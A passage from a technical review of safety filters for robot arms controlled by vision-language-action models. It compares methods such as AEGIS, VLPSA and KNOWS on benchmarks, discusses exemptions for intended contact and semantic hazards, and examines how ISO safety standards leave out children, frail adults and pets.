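| Long | 59.8% | 94.0% | 26.0% | 50.2% |

On the Object tasks, overall completion was 49.5 percent without a filter, 39.0 percent with VLPSA and 68.2 percent with AEGIS. The VLPSA paper reports that failures arose when the VLA tried to pick up an object that the filter would not let it touch. In these cases the VLA had chosen the wrong object, and VLPSA made the robot stall. AEGIS would have let the robot grab the object unless it was the named obstacle.

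VLPSA should in principle have had no collisions. The team attributes the collisions that occurred to obstacles the sensors never observed, objects that slipped in the gripper, and contact with the simulator's invisible collision shapes, which makes the arm deviate from its commanded speed.

### The missing naming errors

The comparison left out the step where AEGIS depends most on recognition. To avoid the overhead of querying a vision-language model, the VLPSA evaluation gave AEGIS the true label of the obstacle in every episode. The 73.0 percent therefore measures how well an ellipsoid around the right object protects a gripper, and does not include the effect of choosing the wrong object.

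Two other groups' results give a rough idea of how much protection AEGIS loses on this benchmark when it relies on a model to name the obstacle instead of using the true labels. Hu and colleagues used GLM-4.5V, and Agarwal used Qwen3-VL. The three studies count collisions differently, so it is best to compare how much AEGIS reduced the collision rate within each. The reduction was 62 percent with GLM-4.5V, 63 percent with Qwen3-VL and 65 percent with the true labels.

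Agarwal also tested the effect of obstacle naming directly, in a version of the benchmark with moving obstacles and with a filter that shares AEGIS's naming step. The collision rate was 22.44 percent whether the detector received the model's own name for the obstacle or a corrected description. In 6 of the 624 episodes, the model gave a plausible but wrong phrase and the filter guarded a different object.

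Naming errors seem to have little effect on SafeLIBERO, but the benchmark makes naming easy because the obstacles are ordinary household objects and the model can choose from a list of likely names. Agarwal's 624 episodes also come from only 13 scenes, so they contain far fewer than 624 independent naming problems.

Vision-language models do worse on harder questions. In one of five trials in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a model that sets safety rules for a mobile robot correctly listed the trash can and the table but missed a wet-floor sign visible in its image. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) tested how well several models could judge whether a robot's situation was a failure, and the best one detected only 56.4 percent of the failures.

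The VLPSA comparison allows a rough estimate of what naming errors would do to AEGIS. Its collision rate is 27.0 percent when the name is right. If a wrong name leaves the real hazard as exposed as no filter would, the rate in those episodes is 76.9 percent. Suppose the model names a fraction e of the obstacles wrongly, and the errors fall evenly across scenes. The collision rate is then

27.0 × (1 − e) + 76.9 × e percent.

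| Obstacles named wrongly | AEGIS's collision rate | Share of the VLA's collisions prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27% | 65% |
| 10% | 32% | 58% |
| 30% | 42% | 45% |
| 50% | 52% | 32% |

VLPSA's collision rate is 8.8 percent regardless of e, which corresponds to preventing 89 percent of the VLA's collisions. The last column shows how well each filter protects against the VLA's own mistakes, and AEGIS's protection shrinks as naming gets worse. Naming errors and VLA mistakes are also likely to increase together, because an object strange enough to confuse the vision-language model may confuse the VLA as well.

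An error in locating the obstacle does less damage than an error in naming it, because a wrong name can put the obstacle's ellipsoid at the other end of the table. When Agarwal shifted the ellipsoid away from the obstacle's true position, the filter kept 92 percent of its benefit at 25 millimeters and 73 percent at 50.

VLPSA can make a naming error too, since it has to know which object to pick up. But it protects everything except the objects it exempts, so if its detector misses the target, the robot just cannot pick it up. AEGIS protects only the object it names, so if its detector misses the obstacle, the arm moves as though it had no filter.

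### A test of the naming step

To measure how much harm naming errors cause, researchers could run every episode several times from the same starting position and with the same random seed, changing only the source of the hazard name AEGIS uses. The runs would use the true name, the model's choice with the list of candidates, the model's choice without the list, and a deliberately wrong name. The last run matters because a wrong name could be worse than no filter if the arm swerves around a harmless box and into the real hazard.

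The obstacles would have to change as well. Montoya and colleagues sorted unknown objects by how closely they resembled a detector's training categories, and the same sorting would work here, from an unusual mug to a folded pushchair. Each scene should contain several obstacles, because AEGIS has to decide which one is most critical, and one added object hardly tests that. The objects should also vary, since fifty arrangements of the same milk carton would add little. With 200 different objects and a true error rate of 10 percent, the estimated rate would typically be off by about 2 percentage points.

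The scoring also needs to cover more than one object. In the *SafeLIBERO* benchmark's instructions, the collision check begins by identifying the one obstacle in the workspace, so a filter that protects this obstacle could pass even if the arm sweeps a bowl off the table. Zhen and colleagues instead count collisions with every object that the task does not involve.

Researchers should also record each name, each detection box and the share of the object that the ellipsoid covers, to tell naming errors from locating and fitting errors. They should run the equivalent test on VLPSA, taking its target in turn from the true label, from its detector and from a deliberate error.

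### Trials on real arms

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on a Franka Emika Panda in two tasks, each with two obstacle arrangements. The unfiltered VLA ran into the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them. They show this in video comparisons and give no success or collision rates for these tests.

The VLPSA team also relied on demonstrations. They trained π0.5 further on 430 examples of a person steering a Franka FR3 to put a banana in a bowl, with no obstacles on the table. In clutter, the robot finished the task both with and without the filter, but without it the robot hit several objects, and with it none. In a longer trial, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the robot completed the task twice, and the barrier function stayed positive throughout. This is a harder test of perception than an earlier experiment by Wilkinson and colleagues, in which the moving obstacle was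 another robot arm and the software calculated its position from its reported joint angles.

YOLO, the trained detector that marks which parts of the map to clear, drew boxes around the banana and the bowl. Detectors of this kind commonly learn both categories, so the trial did not test what happens with an unfamiliar target. Clearing a box may also remove other things inside it from the map, such as the fingers of a child reaching for the banana.

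Agarwal reports a physical test on a small SO-101 arm with a bottle or a box in the way. The filter guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm. The arm touched the obstacle in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and in 11 of 16 without it. It completed the placement in 11 episodes with the filter and in 13 without it.

### Rivals with other ways of choosing obstacles

*Your Model Already Knows* identifies the target using the VLA's attention heads, components that weight parts of an image by their relevance to the next output. The researchers profiled these heads in four episodes and found one that reliably concentrates on the object the hand is heading for. Their filter, KNOWS, exempts this object and treats all others as obstacles. If the top two candidates' scores are too close, it exempts nothing.

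This takes less than a millisecond per query, so KNOWS can update the target throughout the task, along with the position of every object it tracks. The team added a third difficulty level to SafeLIBERO in which the obstacle moves, and compared KNOWS with a stand-in for AEGIS that received the obstacle's true position at the start and never updated it. Averaged over the four suites, the collision rates were as follows:

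| Obstacles | No filter | Position fixed at the start | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 82% | 21% | 27% |
| Moving | 76% | 71% | 27% |

KNOWS has two weaknesses that VLPSA does not share. It can avoid only objects that its segmentation model has outlined, and the team trained that model on the movable objects in these scenes. It also takes its target from the VLA, so it exempts whatever the VLA is reaching for from avoidance, even if that is the wrong object. VLPSA takes the target from the task description, which is why it could block the VLA's mistaken grabs in the Object suite.

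Agarwal's filter keeps AEGIS's naming step but follows the obstacle by tracking patches of the camera image. It covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids, but not the elbow or upper arm. Across six patterns of obstacle motion, it reduced the collision rate from 65.6 percent to 27.3 percent, while AEGIS reduced it to 35.7 percent. When no safe command exists, the filter lets the VLA's original command through, whereas KNOWS makes an emergency stop.

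The filter of Zhen and colleagues is more like VLPSA. A segmentation model outlines the objects, and the software fits a smooth convex shape around each and treats everything except the target, the destination and the supporting surface as an obstacle. In tests on SafeLIBERO, the robot avoided every object outside the task in 97.4 percent of episodes and finished safely in 59.4 percent. The software builds the shapes only once, at the start, so the filter ignores objects that arrive later, while VLPSA would add them to its map.

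### Safe but unfinished

In Zhen and colleagues' results, too, 38 percent of episodes ended without a collision but with the task unfinished. Agarwal found the same pattern with stationary obstacles, where such episodes rose from 1.5 percent without a filter to 21.9 percent with one that covered the gripper, wrist and forearm.

A filter causes stalls partly because the VLA's commands don't account for it. AEGIS corrects one command at a time, when the hand is already close to the obstacle, and the VLA's next batch of commands may send the hand back toward the obstacle. The corrections can also push the arm into positions that were rare in training. Hu and colleagues observed that after AEGIS lifted the arm unusually high to avoid an obstacle, the VLA sometimes behaved erratically and never returned to the task.

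*Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) corrects the movement while the VLA is still producing it. π0.5 creates a batch of ten actions by refining random numbers in ten steps. After each step, the software predicts the hand's path and, if any part of it comes too close to an obstacle, makes the smallest change to the whole batch that fixes this. The next step refines the corrected batch, so the VLA can adapt the rest of the movement. On the Long tasks, the robot finished 77 percent of the time, against 44 percent in Hu and colleagues' published results for AEGIS. The method protects only the hand, and it doesn't address naming because it took obstacle positions from the simulator.

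In *DetAug*, O'Mahoney, Zoellner and Havoutis (2026) argue that a filter cannot produce a detour the controller never learned. They took demonstrations without obstacles, bent the stretches between grasp and release into random arcs, and trained a controller to follow any arc it is given. In simulation, the robot generates 32 candidate movements with different arcs and carries out the one with the lowest collision cost. The cost is calculated only from the obstacle's geometry, so the robot doesn't need to know what the obstacle is.

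O'Mahoney and colleagues tested both methods on a real arm with four kinds of obstacle, making ten attempts per method with each. Their own method, VLPSA, succeeded in 87.5 percent of attempts. AEGIS succeeded in 30 percent, ranging from five of ten with cups to one of ten with a rack. It struggled with large detours, and its corrections disturbed the grasp. The tests used a much smaller controller than π0.5, the VLA that AEGIS was built for, so the 30 percent may not carry over to π0.5.

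Some stalls are unavoidable. O'Mahoney and colleagues excluded about 20 percent of the SafeLIBERO tasks because every grasp shown in the training data would have hit the obstacle. No method they tried scored much above zero on these tasks.

Other stalls come from how the filter works. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) tested a filter that looks ahead in a simulator with the exact positions of all objects. With π0.5 on one benchmark, the share of safe episodes rose from 65.7 to 91.4 percent, and task success fell by less than 3 percentage points. Training alone has not been enough so far. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) found that more varied collision-free demonstrations made VLAs safer but did not eliminate poor paths. But a controller trained on detours could run above a filter like VLPSA. The controller would propose a way around the obstacle, and the filter would intervene only when the proposal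 was wrong.

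## Contact the robot must make and hazards that have no shape

VLPSA lets an arm work in clutter by clearing the object to be grasped from its occupancy map. Almost every useful task needs a similar exemption for the contact it requires. The shapes in a scene don't determine which contact to permit, and they don't reveal every danger. A filter that only prevents collisions won't stop an arm from holding a cup of water over a laptop, because the cup doesn't touch the laptop.

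### Touching one switch and not its neighbor

Electrical switching is a hard case for permitted contact because the object the robot must touch often sits beside an identical one it must not touch. Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, put a Unitree G1 in front of two wall-mounted safety switches. An operator wearing a virtual-reality headset moved the robot's arms, and a filter checked each command before it reached the motors. The robot worked the switch handles with a rigid tool on its right wrist.

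Before the work starts, the robot stands still and records the scene with its head-mounted depth camera. Someone marks the cabinets, the handles and two areas of wall in the image, and the software turns them into boxes. The operator then chooses the left or right switch as the target, and the software deletes the target's whole box, including the cabinet. Three boxes remain, one for the other switch and two for the wall.

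The filter keeps the tool at least 5 centimeters from these boxes. Its barrier function is the distance beyond that margin, which may shrink by at most 35 percent per control step, at about 50 steps a second. A tool moving straight at the wrong switch at 0.2 meters per second therefore keeps its speed until it is about 1 centimeter from the margin. If the operator keeps pushing at the margin, the arm returns to its starting pose and waits until the operator recalibrates and restarts it.

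The operator made 12 attempts from two standing positions, each time trying to operate the target switch and then deliberately pushing the tool toward the other one. The robot operated the target in 10 attempts and never touched the wrong switch. Both failures came when the operator changed targets without moving the robot, which left the new target out of reach. The arm returned to its starting pose automatically in 11 attempts. In the other, the tool moved past the edge of the forbidden box to a position where the software could not calculate its constraints, and the arm froze for 61 seconds until the operator requested a manual return. With only 12 attempts, these results are compatible with a true wrong-contact rate of about one in five. The switches also carried no current.

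The most serious remaining error is choosing the wrong target. The filter would then let the tool touch the wrong switch and keep it away from the right one. Liu and colleagues rely on the operator and the switching procedure to prevent this, and cite one utility that requires workers to check a device's nameplate and location before operating it. The scene model is also fixed once work begins, so it would not include a coworker's hand placed on the panel afterward. And the filter covers only the tool, so the robot's elbow could still hit the neighboring cabinet.

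An exemption can also be too broad. Liu and colleagues studied this in simulation, where the G1 pressed a guarded button with its index finger next to two other buttons. They ran four versions of the system on nine combinations of panel position and operator input:

| Version | Pressed the button and withdrew | Did so safely | Touched something forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
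| Whole target exempt | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Only the fingertip exempt | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| Only the fingertip exempt, with limits on direction | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

When the filter exempted the whole target, a swiveling motion pressed the middle finger against the button's guard with up to 9 newtons for about five seconds. The narrower exemption allowed only the pad of the index finger to touch the button, and only from the press until the finger had withdrawn. The limits on direction kept the finger centered and made it withdraw straight outward. The filter had exact geometry in this simulation. The physical robot used the broad exemption and a tool without fingers, and nobody has yet tested the narrow exemption on hardware.

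### Who decides what to exempt

Gadde, Mailk and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets*, take the opposite approach with RECAL, a learned layer that adjusts the commands of a humanoid's walking and arm controller. RECAL compares 37 points on the robot and any object it holds with a point cloud of the surroundings, and treats contact with anything in that cloud as forbidden. It has no object categories, so it treats an unfamiliar object the same way as a shelf. In the hardest simulated reaching tasks, the robot avoided all collisions in 81 percent of episodes with RECAL and 45 percent without it. When the robot held an object, the figures were 72 and 39 percent.

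The same rule prevents RECAL from pressing a switch. Another program must first remove the switch's points from the point cloud, and Gadde and colleagues do not supply one. They list intentional contact and movable obstacles among the things the layer cannot handle. RECAL learned by imitating other programs, so it has no proof of safety. It also gives no signal when no collision-free motion exists.

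WBAG, the whole-arm filter of Zhen and colleagues, does separate the target from other objects, using each object's role in the task. In their tests, the simulator supplied the roles of target, destination and supporting surface, and the segmentation model searched for ten fixed phrases, such as "bottle", "bowl" and "blue moka pot". WBAG avoided collisions in 97.4 percent of episodes, but with correct roles and a list that suited the benchmark. It would not treat a pair of eyeglasses as an obstacle if they matched none of the phrases, whereas RECAL would avoid them if its cameras registered them.

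*SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, uses a stricter default. It lists the allowed contacts, including the robot with the object it is handling, the robot with the handle of a door it must open, and a held object with its destination, and forbids any other contact, however light. This default is as cautious as FreeMove's, but the simulator reports exactly which objects are touching. A real robot has to infer that from its sensors, which may register only the outermost surface.

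### A blanket with a foot under it

Suppose a child is asleep on a sofa under a 1.5 by 2 meter blanket, and someone tells the robot to pick up the blanket. One of the child's feet makes a bump 8 centimeters high. The depth camera measures only the cloth there, so every point it records on the bump belongs to the blanket.

Until the instruction arrives, an occupancy filter protects the foot without recognizing it, because the cells along the surface of the bump are occupied. Then the segmentation model correctly outlines the blanket and the software exempts it from the filter, so the foot loses its protection too, even though every component has worked as designed. After the grasp, WBAG would enclose the visible blanket in one smooth shape and treat everything inside it, including the foot, as part of the load. WBAG adjusts only the arm's motion and passes on the gripper command unchanged,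 so it would not stop the fingers from closing on the foot.

The speed cap still applies because it does not depend on the map. For the 5.5-kilogram arm in the earlier examples, the limit for a trapped adult hand was 0.21 meters per second. That softens the first touch but does not limit how hard the arm then squeezes. Torque sensors in the joints can detect the foot through the cloth once the arm presses on it with about 10 newtons. But the gripper has to touch the sofa to gather up the blanket, so the software probably allows some force there. If it allows 30 newtons on a cushion, the arm can press on the foot just as hard.

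The joints cannot measure how hard the gripper squeezes, so the gripper needs its own force limit. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, each finger has to press with about 10 newtons to lift a one-kilogram blanket. Capping the force slightly above that would let the robot lift the blanket without crushing a foot. The gripper should also close almost fully on cloth, so if the fingers stop 5 centimeters apart, something is probably inside.

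The arm has one more chance to detect a person's leg when it lifts the blanket. The blanket alone pulls down with about 10 newtons, and a foot and part of a leg weighing another kilogram would double that. This helps only if the software compares the load with the blanket's expected weight, rather than assuming that everything it lifted is blanket.

A narrower exemption would prevent most of this. Suppose the software exempts only a patch 10 centimeters square, 1/300 of the blanket. A foot 20 centimeters long and 8 wide that could lie anywhere under the blanket, parallel to its edges, would overlap that patch about 2 percent of the time. The robot can reduce the risk further by choosing a corner where the map is flat, without recognizing what might be underneath. If the map updates continuously, the foot would appear on it as the blanket comes away and would be protected again. WBAG builds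 its shapes only once, so it would not register the foot.

### A cup of water over a laptop

A collision filter can also permit too much. Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, call a rule such as "do not carry water over a laptop" a semantic constraint, because it depends on what the objects are. Their filter turns a language model's judgment into a barrier function in four steps:

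1. The software builds a 3D map from 50 to 200 depth images. It separates the map into objects and gives each one the closest label from the category list of ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scenes.
2. The language model, GPT-4o, receives the name of the held object, the name of another object and a spatial relationship such as "above" or "under". It judges whether the combination is unsafe. The software asks several times and takes the majority answer.
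3. If "cup of water above laptop" is unsafe, the software copies the laptop's points, raises the copy beyond the robot's reach, and fits a smooth shape around both. The result is a forbidden column over the laptop.
4. A barrier function h is zero on the column's surface and positive outside it. The filter limits how fast h may shrink, as it does near a solid obstacle.

The language model also decides whether the robot should be cautious near an object, which makes the permitted approach slower. In one demonstration, the researchers let h shrink at a rate of at most h² normally and a quarter of that with caution. Take a round column with a radius a of 20 centimeters and a hand moving straight toward its center from a distance x. Then h = (x/a)² − 1, and the highest permitted speed is

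v = h² × a² / (2x).

At 20 centimeters from the column's surface, x is 0.4 meters and h is 3, so the hand may move at 0.45 meters per second normally and 0.11 with caution. At 10 centimeters, the limits are 0.10 and 0.03.

To keep the cup upright, the filter only penalizes rotation when it chooses among commands, so its guarantee does not cover a spill caused by tilting.

Brunke and colleagues had a person steer a robot arm through three tabletop scenes with various objects in its hand, five times for each combination. The table gives the average share of the time in which the arm violated at least one constraint, for five of the eight combinations:

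| Scene and held object | No filter | Collision filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, dry sponge | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, cup of water | 59% | 42% | 0% |
| Laptop and books, lit candle | 65% | 51% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, cup of water | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Balloons and paper towel, knife | 49% | 31% | 0% |

The collision filter was enough for the dry sponge and for water near balloons, because the held object created no semantic hazard in those cases. In the other rows, it left the arm in forbidden space a third to half of the time. The zeros in the last column show that the filter enforces the constraints on its list, but not that the list is complete. The language model wrote the list, and a hazard it left out would not count as a violation.

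Brunke and colleagues separately checked the list against more than 50 constraints written in advance. The model found 99 percent of them, but only 60 percent of the constraints it proposed were correct, so it would add about 66 unnecessary ones for every 100 real ones. The team adjusted the prompt until the results on a validation set were good enough, so performance in a new kitchen may be worse.

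*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) criticizes the method for relying on predefined spatial relationships and ignoring how a scene's layout affects the spread of risk. For example, a shelf above the laptop might catch the water, but the forbidden column would still include the space over the shelf.

### If the laptop is missing from the map

The semantic filter and its collision constraints use the same map of objects, so one failure in the map disables both protections, as when a detector and its safety layer share a camera. If the map omits the laptop, because the segmentation missed it or somebody put it on the table after the scan, the robot has no forbidden column or collision constraint for it. The arm could then carry water over the laptop or knock it to the floor.

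A wrong label does less damage. The laptop's points are still on the map, so the arm avoids hitting it, but the column depends on the label. If the software calls the laptop a book, the language model may still rule out carrying water over it, as it did in the scene with only books. If the software calls it a tray, the column probably disappears.

Building the collision constraints from an occupancy map instead would separate these failures, so an unrecognized laptop would lose its protection from spills but keep its protection from impact. The map would have to include objects even where the segmentation model has outlined nothing. *Embedding Semantic Risk into Distance Fields and CBFs* (2026) combines semantic segmentation with a distance field of the scene in a single filter for navigation and remote control. This filter could also separate the failures if unlabeled surfaces stay in the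 field.

### Physical hazards and semantic ones

Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety*, measured how much geometry misses. Their system gives a vision-language model one picture and the instruction. The model may reject the task or choose hazards from a short menu, such as "avoid above" or "avoid inside", and the software turns its choices into forbidden regions. The team tested it in simulation against plain obstacle avoidance. The table gives the share of runs that finished the task without violating a hazard region:

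| Task | Obstacle avoidance only | With hazard reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Put a coffee cup beside a laptop | 10% | 60% |
| Open a drawer with a plant nearby | 0% | 80% |
| Carry a raw, dripping steak to a cutting board | 0% | 58% |
| Harmless versions of the three tasks (average) | 100% | 97% |

Averaged over all six scenarios, obstacle avoidance scored 51.7 percent and the full system scored 81.4 percent. The obstacle avoidance average is misleading because nearly all of it comes from scenes where nothing could go wrong.

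Some tasks, such as putting a metal cup in a microwave, are dangerous however carefully the arm moves, so the robot has to refuse them. The system refused all 96 runs of such tasks and none of the 183 others. When the model received only the written instruction, it also refused all the dangerous runs, but it refused 42 of 90 harmless ones too. With the picture added but not the menu, it refused 49 of the 90. It stopped refusing harmless tasks only when it had both the picture and the menu.

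Sosa Guzmán and colleagues used GPT-4o for these tests, but they also compared how well newer models recognize hazards. GPT-6 missed 2.5 percent of the hazards with an ordinary prompt and 3.8 percent with the menu. Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 0.7 percent with the prompt and 23.6 percent with the menu. So a strong model can recognize nearly all the hazards in simple scenes, but changing how the software queries it can make it miss many more. The menu also excludes hazards that build up over time, such as a towel left beside a hot stove.

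*LIBERO-Safety* tests physical and semantic hazards in separate suites. In its hardest test of avoiding a human hand holding an object, π0.5, trained on 500 demonstrations per task, collided in 10 percent of attempts and finished safely in 51 percent. A conventional motion planner given the exact position of every obstacle had no collisions and finished 87 percent of attempts. In a tabletop test, replacing familiar objects with unseen ones raised π0.5's collision rate only from 2.7 to 3.3 percent, while moving the objects to new positions raised it to 6.3 percent.

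The semantic suite gives a model a picture and an instruction and records how often it refuses a dangerous request. Two open models made for robots, RoboBrain2.0 and RynnBrain-CoP, had the following refusal rates:

| Kind of request | RoboBrain2.0 | RynnBrain-CoP |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful | 80% | 56% |
| Violates physical common sense | 40% | 72% |
| Dangerous only because of the surroundings | 20% | 36% |

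These rates are not directly comparable with the collision rates. The semantic suite tests different models, which had no training on the benchmark and did not have to move anything, and each rate comes from only five tasks. The results for larger models in the previous comparison also suggest that the low refusal rates are partly due to model size. Even so, exact geometry eliminated the planner's collisions, but more precise geometry would not help a robot decide whether to put a fork in a toaster.

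### Adding constraints and removing them

One response to these two cases is to let labels only add constraints, so that recognition failures cannot weaken the geometric layer. The robot may go only where both the geometric and semantic layers permit. If a model fails to recognize a laptop, the robot falls back on the ordinary collision avoidance it would have without the model. If the model wrongly forbids something, the robot takes a detour or gives up.

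This is a good rule for hazards like spilled water, but adding constraints can cause harm. Suppose a child reaches toward the arm from the left while the column over the laptop blocks its retreat to the right. If both constraints are absolute, the filter may find no permitted motion and stop the arm where the child can hit it. The filter therefore needs to rank its constraints, and here the semantic constraint should give way because injuring the child is worse than wetting the laptop.

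People who build manipulation robots reply that a robot must also be able to remove constraints. *Learning to Nudge* (2026) notes that avoiding all contact makes many tasks in crowded scenes infeasible, and proposes barrier functions that judge the safety of contact with each object separately. When Zhen and colleagues extended a simple gripper filter from one designated obstacle to every object outside the task, collision-free episodes rose from 73 to 83 percent, but safe completions fell from 56 to 46 percent. That filter still had to exempt the target.

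Both replies are right, but the errors they risk differ greatly in severity. Suppose a geometric layer normally misses 5 percent of recognition failures, and in one failure out of five the software also exempts the object it should have protected. By the formula for shared causes, the layer now misses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 24 percent of these failures, so it catches 76 percent instead of 95 percent. An exemption should therefore be as small and as brief as the task allows. When the software cannot tell which of two objects is the target, it should exempt neither and ask.

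Replacing the prohibition with a weaker limit, instead of deleting it, also helps. In Liu and colleagues' simulation, the fingertip could compress against the button by only 2 millimeters and push it in at no more than 25 millimeters per second. With similar limits for the blanket, the robot would approach slowly, grip lightly and stop at any unexpected resistance, which would protect a foot it never recognized. Force limits work less well for sharp tools, which the robot does need to label because a knife and a spatula can occupy nearly the same space.

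## Who the limits were written for: from factory standards to the home

A robot can apply a stopping distance or a force limit without recognizing anyone, but these limits depend on measurements of people, such as how fast they walk or how hard a block can press on them before it hurts. Engineers take most of these numbers from standards, and each standard has a scope that states which machines, places and people it covers. The scopes of the factory standards exclude homes, and one also excludes children.

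### What the factory standards leave out

ISO 10218-2:2025 covers setting up industrial robots in a workplace. It excludes service robots and consumer products because the public can have access to them, and it also excludes hazards that arise "when the public or non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). A robot cell that meets the standard on a normal day is therefore outside its scope during a school visit.

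The walking speed of 1.6 meters per second comes from ISO 13855, which covers the placement of light curtains, scanners and similar safeguards. The 2024 edition applies only to "the protection of persons 14 years and older" and excludes running, jumping and falling (ISO, 2024). According to a note, other kinds of approach can be faster or slower than the speeds used in the standard. The standard also excludes "gravity falls", which seem to include a humanoid toppling across a light curtain.

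These exclusions make sense in a workplace, where an employer can train staff, forbid running and keep children out. A designer may still use 1.6 meters per second for a home robot, but the standard does not support that choice.

### Why applications are collaborative and robots are not

The 2025 edition took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). It absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification that contained the pain limits. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the main text now sets requirements for each method of working near people. Annex M lists force and pressure limits for 29 regions of the body, and Annex N describes how to measure a contact. Annex N is only guidance, but the main text makes the measurement mandatory. Other annex material explains how to calculate separation distances.

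The new edition uses the word "collaborative" only for applications, which include the workpiece, the program and any supporting machines. The same arm can be harmless with a foam gripper and dangerous with a blade, so a buyer would learn little about the risk from a label on the arm.

This reasoning is sound, but it is hard to apply in a home. In a factory, an integrator (the company that sets up the robot) assesses one application before anybody works beside it, and the 2025 edition lists 22 kinds of task for the integrator to consider. A home robot controlled by a VLA gets a new application whenever somebody gives it a new instruction, and no integrator measures the contact forces again when the chore changes from folding towels to unloading knives. The maker has to choose limits that are safe for every chore it allows, or rely on software to recognize the chore.

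### A running child

The protective separation distance grows quickly with the person's speed. Take the arm from the FreeMove example, which moves at 1 meter per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes in 0.5. If a child runs toward it at 3 meters per second, about 11 kilometers an hour, the child covers 2.10 meters in that time where a walking adult covers 1.12. The robot's own travel and the allowances stay the same, so

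S = 2.10 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.33 = 2.88 meters.

The next table repeats the calculation for other speeds. It adds the humanoid that Ding and colleagues studied, using their light-curtain formula and a response time of 1.1 seconds, and assuming the robot is not walking toward the person. The two higher speeds are illustrative because the standard has no value for a running child.

| Speed of the person | Arm | Humanoid |
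|---|---|---|
| 1.6 m/s (walking speed in the standard) | 1.90 m | 1.89 m |
| 2.0 m/s (Veo's assumption) | 2.18 m | 2.33 m |
| 3.0 m/s | 2.88 m | 3.43 m |
| 4.0 m/s | 3.58 m | 4.53 m |

Few living rooms are big enough to leave 3.4 meters of clear floor on every side of a robot. A humanoid that kept this distance would hardly move while a child was awake in the house.

If the arm keeps using 1.90 meters, the running child reaches it half a second after crossing the line, while the arm is still moving at 0.4 meters per second. They collide at 3.4 meters per second. With an effective mass of 5.5 kilograms for the arm and 10 kilograms for the child's torso, the collision has about 20 joules of energy. Even if the arm had stopped in time, the energy would have been 16 joules, ten times the adult limit for the chest, because the child supplies most of the speed. The premise that a stationary robot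 is safe holds much better for a walking adult than for a running toddler. Rounded edges and soft covers would help more here than earlier braking.

Moving slowly also helps. If the arm moves at 0.25 meters per second, the distance for the running child drops from 2.88 to 1.37 meters, because the arm stops sooner and the child has less time to cover ground.

The mismatch also limits how well a geometric layer can protect people the robot does not recognize, as glass did for the walking robot. If a home robot fails to recognize a running child, a safety distance based on walking speed is too short, however good the sensors are. A detector trained mostly on pictures of adults may miss children more often, which would make such failures more common.

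### Contact limits for bodies nobody has tested

The contact speed limit depends partly on the force the body tolerates, its stiffness and its effective mass. The standard gives no values for these in infants, frail adults or pets.

A child's mass is easy to estimate, but changing only the mass in the formula perversely raises the speed limit, because a lighter body moves out of the way more easily. For the 5.5-kilogram arm and an adult torso of 40 kilograms, the limit was 0.81 meters per second. With a torso of 10 kilograms and the same energy limit, it rises to 0.95. The energy limit would have to fall by more than a quarter just to bring the speed back to the adult's. There is no agreed figure for how much force a child's chest can tolerate, but if it were half the adult's at the same stiffness, the limit would be 0.47 meters per second.

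Researchers could not repeat the Mainz study on infants, because no ethics committee would let them press a metal block against a baby until it hurt, and a baby could not report when pressure became pain. They would have to infer a limit from accident records, tissue measurements or simulations, and then agree on a safety margin.

A person's height also affects which part of the body the arm might hit. A two-year-old's face is about level with a dining table. An engineer who expects only adults' hands there might let the arm move at 1.35 meters per second, the limit for a hand that is free to recoil. If the arm hit the child's face at that speed, the layer would be working as designed, but the collision would have about 1.8 joules of energy, assuming a 3-kilogram head. That is 16 times the limit for an adult face.

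Pain may be the wrong measure for a frail adult. Someone who weighs 60 kilograms, with their center of mass 10 centimeters in front of their heels, tips backward under a steady push of about 50 newtons at a height of 1.2 meters unless they step back. A healthy volunteer steps back without thinking, but a person with a walking frame may fall and break a hip. The standard allows three times that force against a trapped upper arm. People with nerve damage or dementia may also not notice or report pain that would make someone else pull away.

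Pets pose a more basic problem because there is no pain study to extend. A limit would also need to cover animals from hamsters to large dogs, so a maker would probably have to plan for the smallest animal or accept that the robot may injure it.

ISO's robotics committee has a working group on "Biomechanical Data and Validation Methods for Physical Human-Robot Interactions", which could eventually supply some of the missing values for people.

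### The standard for service robots

ISO 13482 is the standard meant for robots outside factories and hospitals. The current edition dates from 2014, and its replacement has been in progress for years. National standards bodies voted on a draft between August and November 2024, and ISO registered the final draft for formal approval on 24 July 2025. ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026, and the new edition does not appear to have been published since.

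The 2024 draft covers stationary, mobile and wearable robots in personal and professional service. It excludes toys, medical devices and robots that travel faster than 20 kilometers per hour, and it "is limited primarily to human safety" (ISO, 2024). The kitten and the wine glass are therefore mostly outside the home standard as well.

The draft allows for contact between service robots and people. It has clauses on collisions, physical contact during interaction, force control, speed control, and sensing of objects and floors. Its definitions don't set numerical limits. An "allowed contact" is any contact that the manufacturer permits, and a "hazardous force" is one that creates an unacceptable risk. A manufacturer can therefore set a lower limit for a robot that works among toddlers, but two manufacturers can also choose different limits for the same household.

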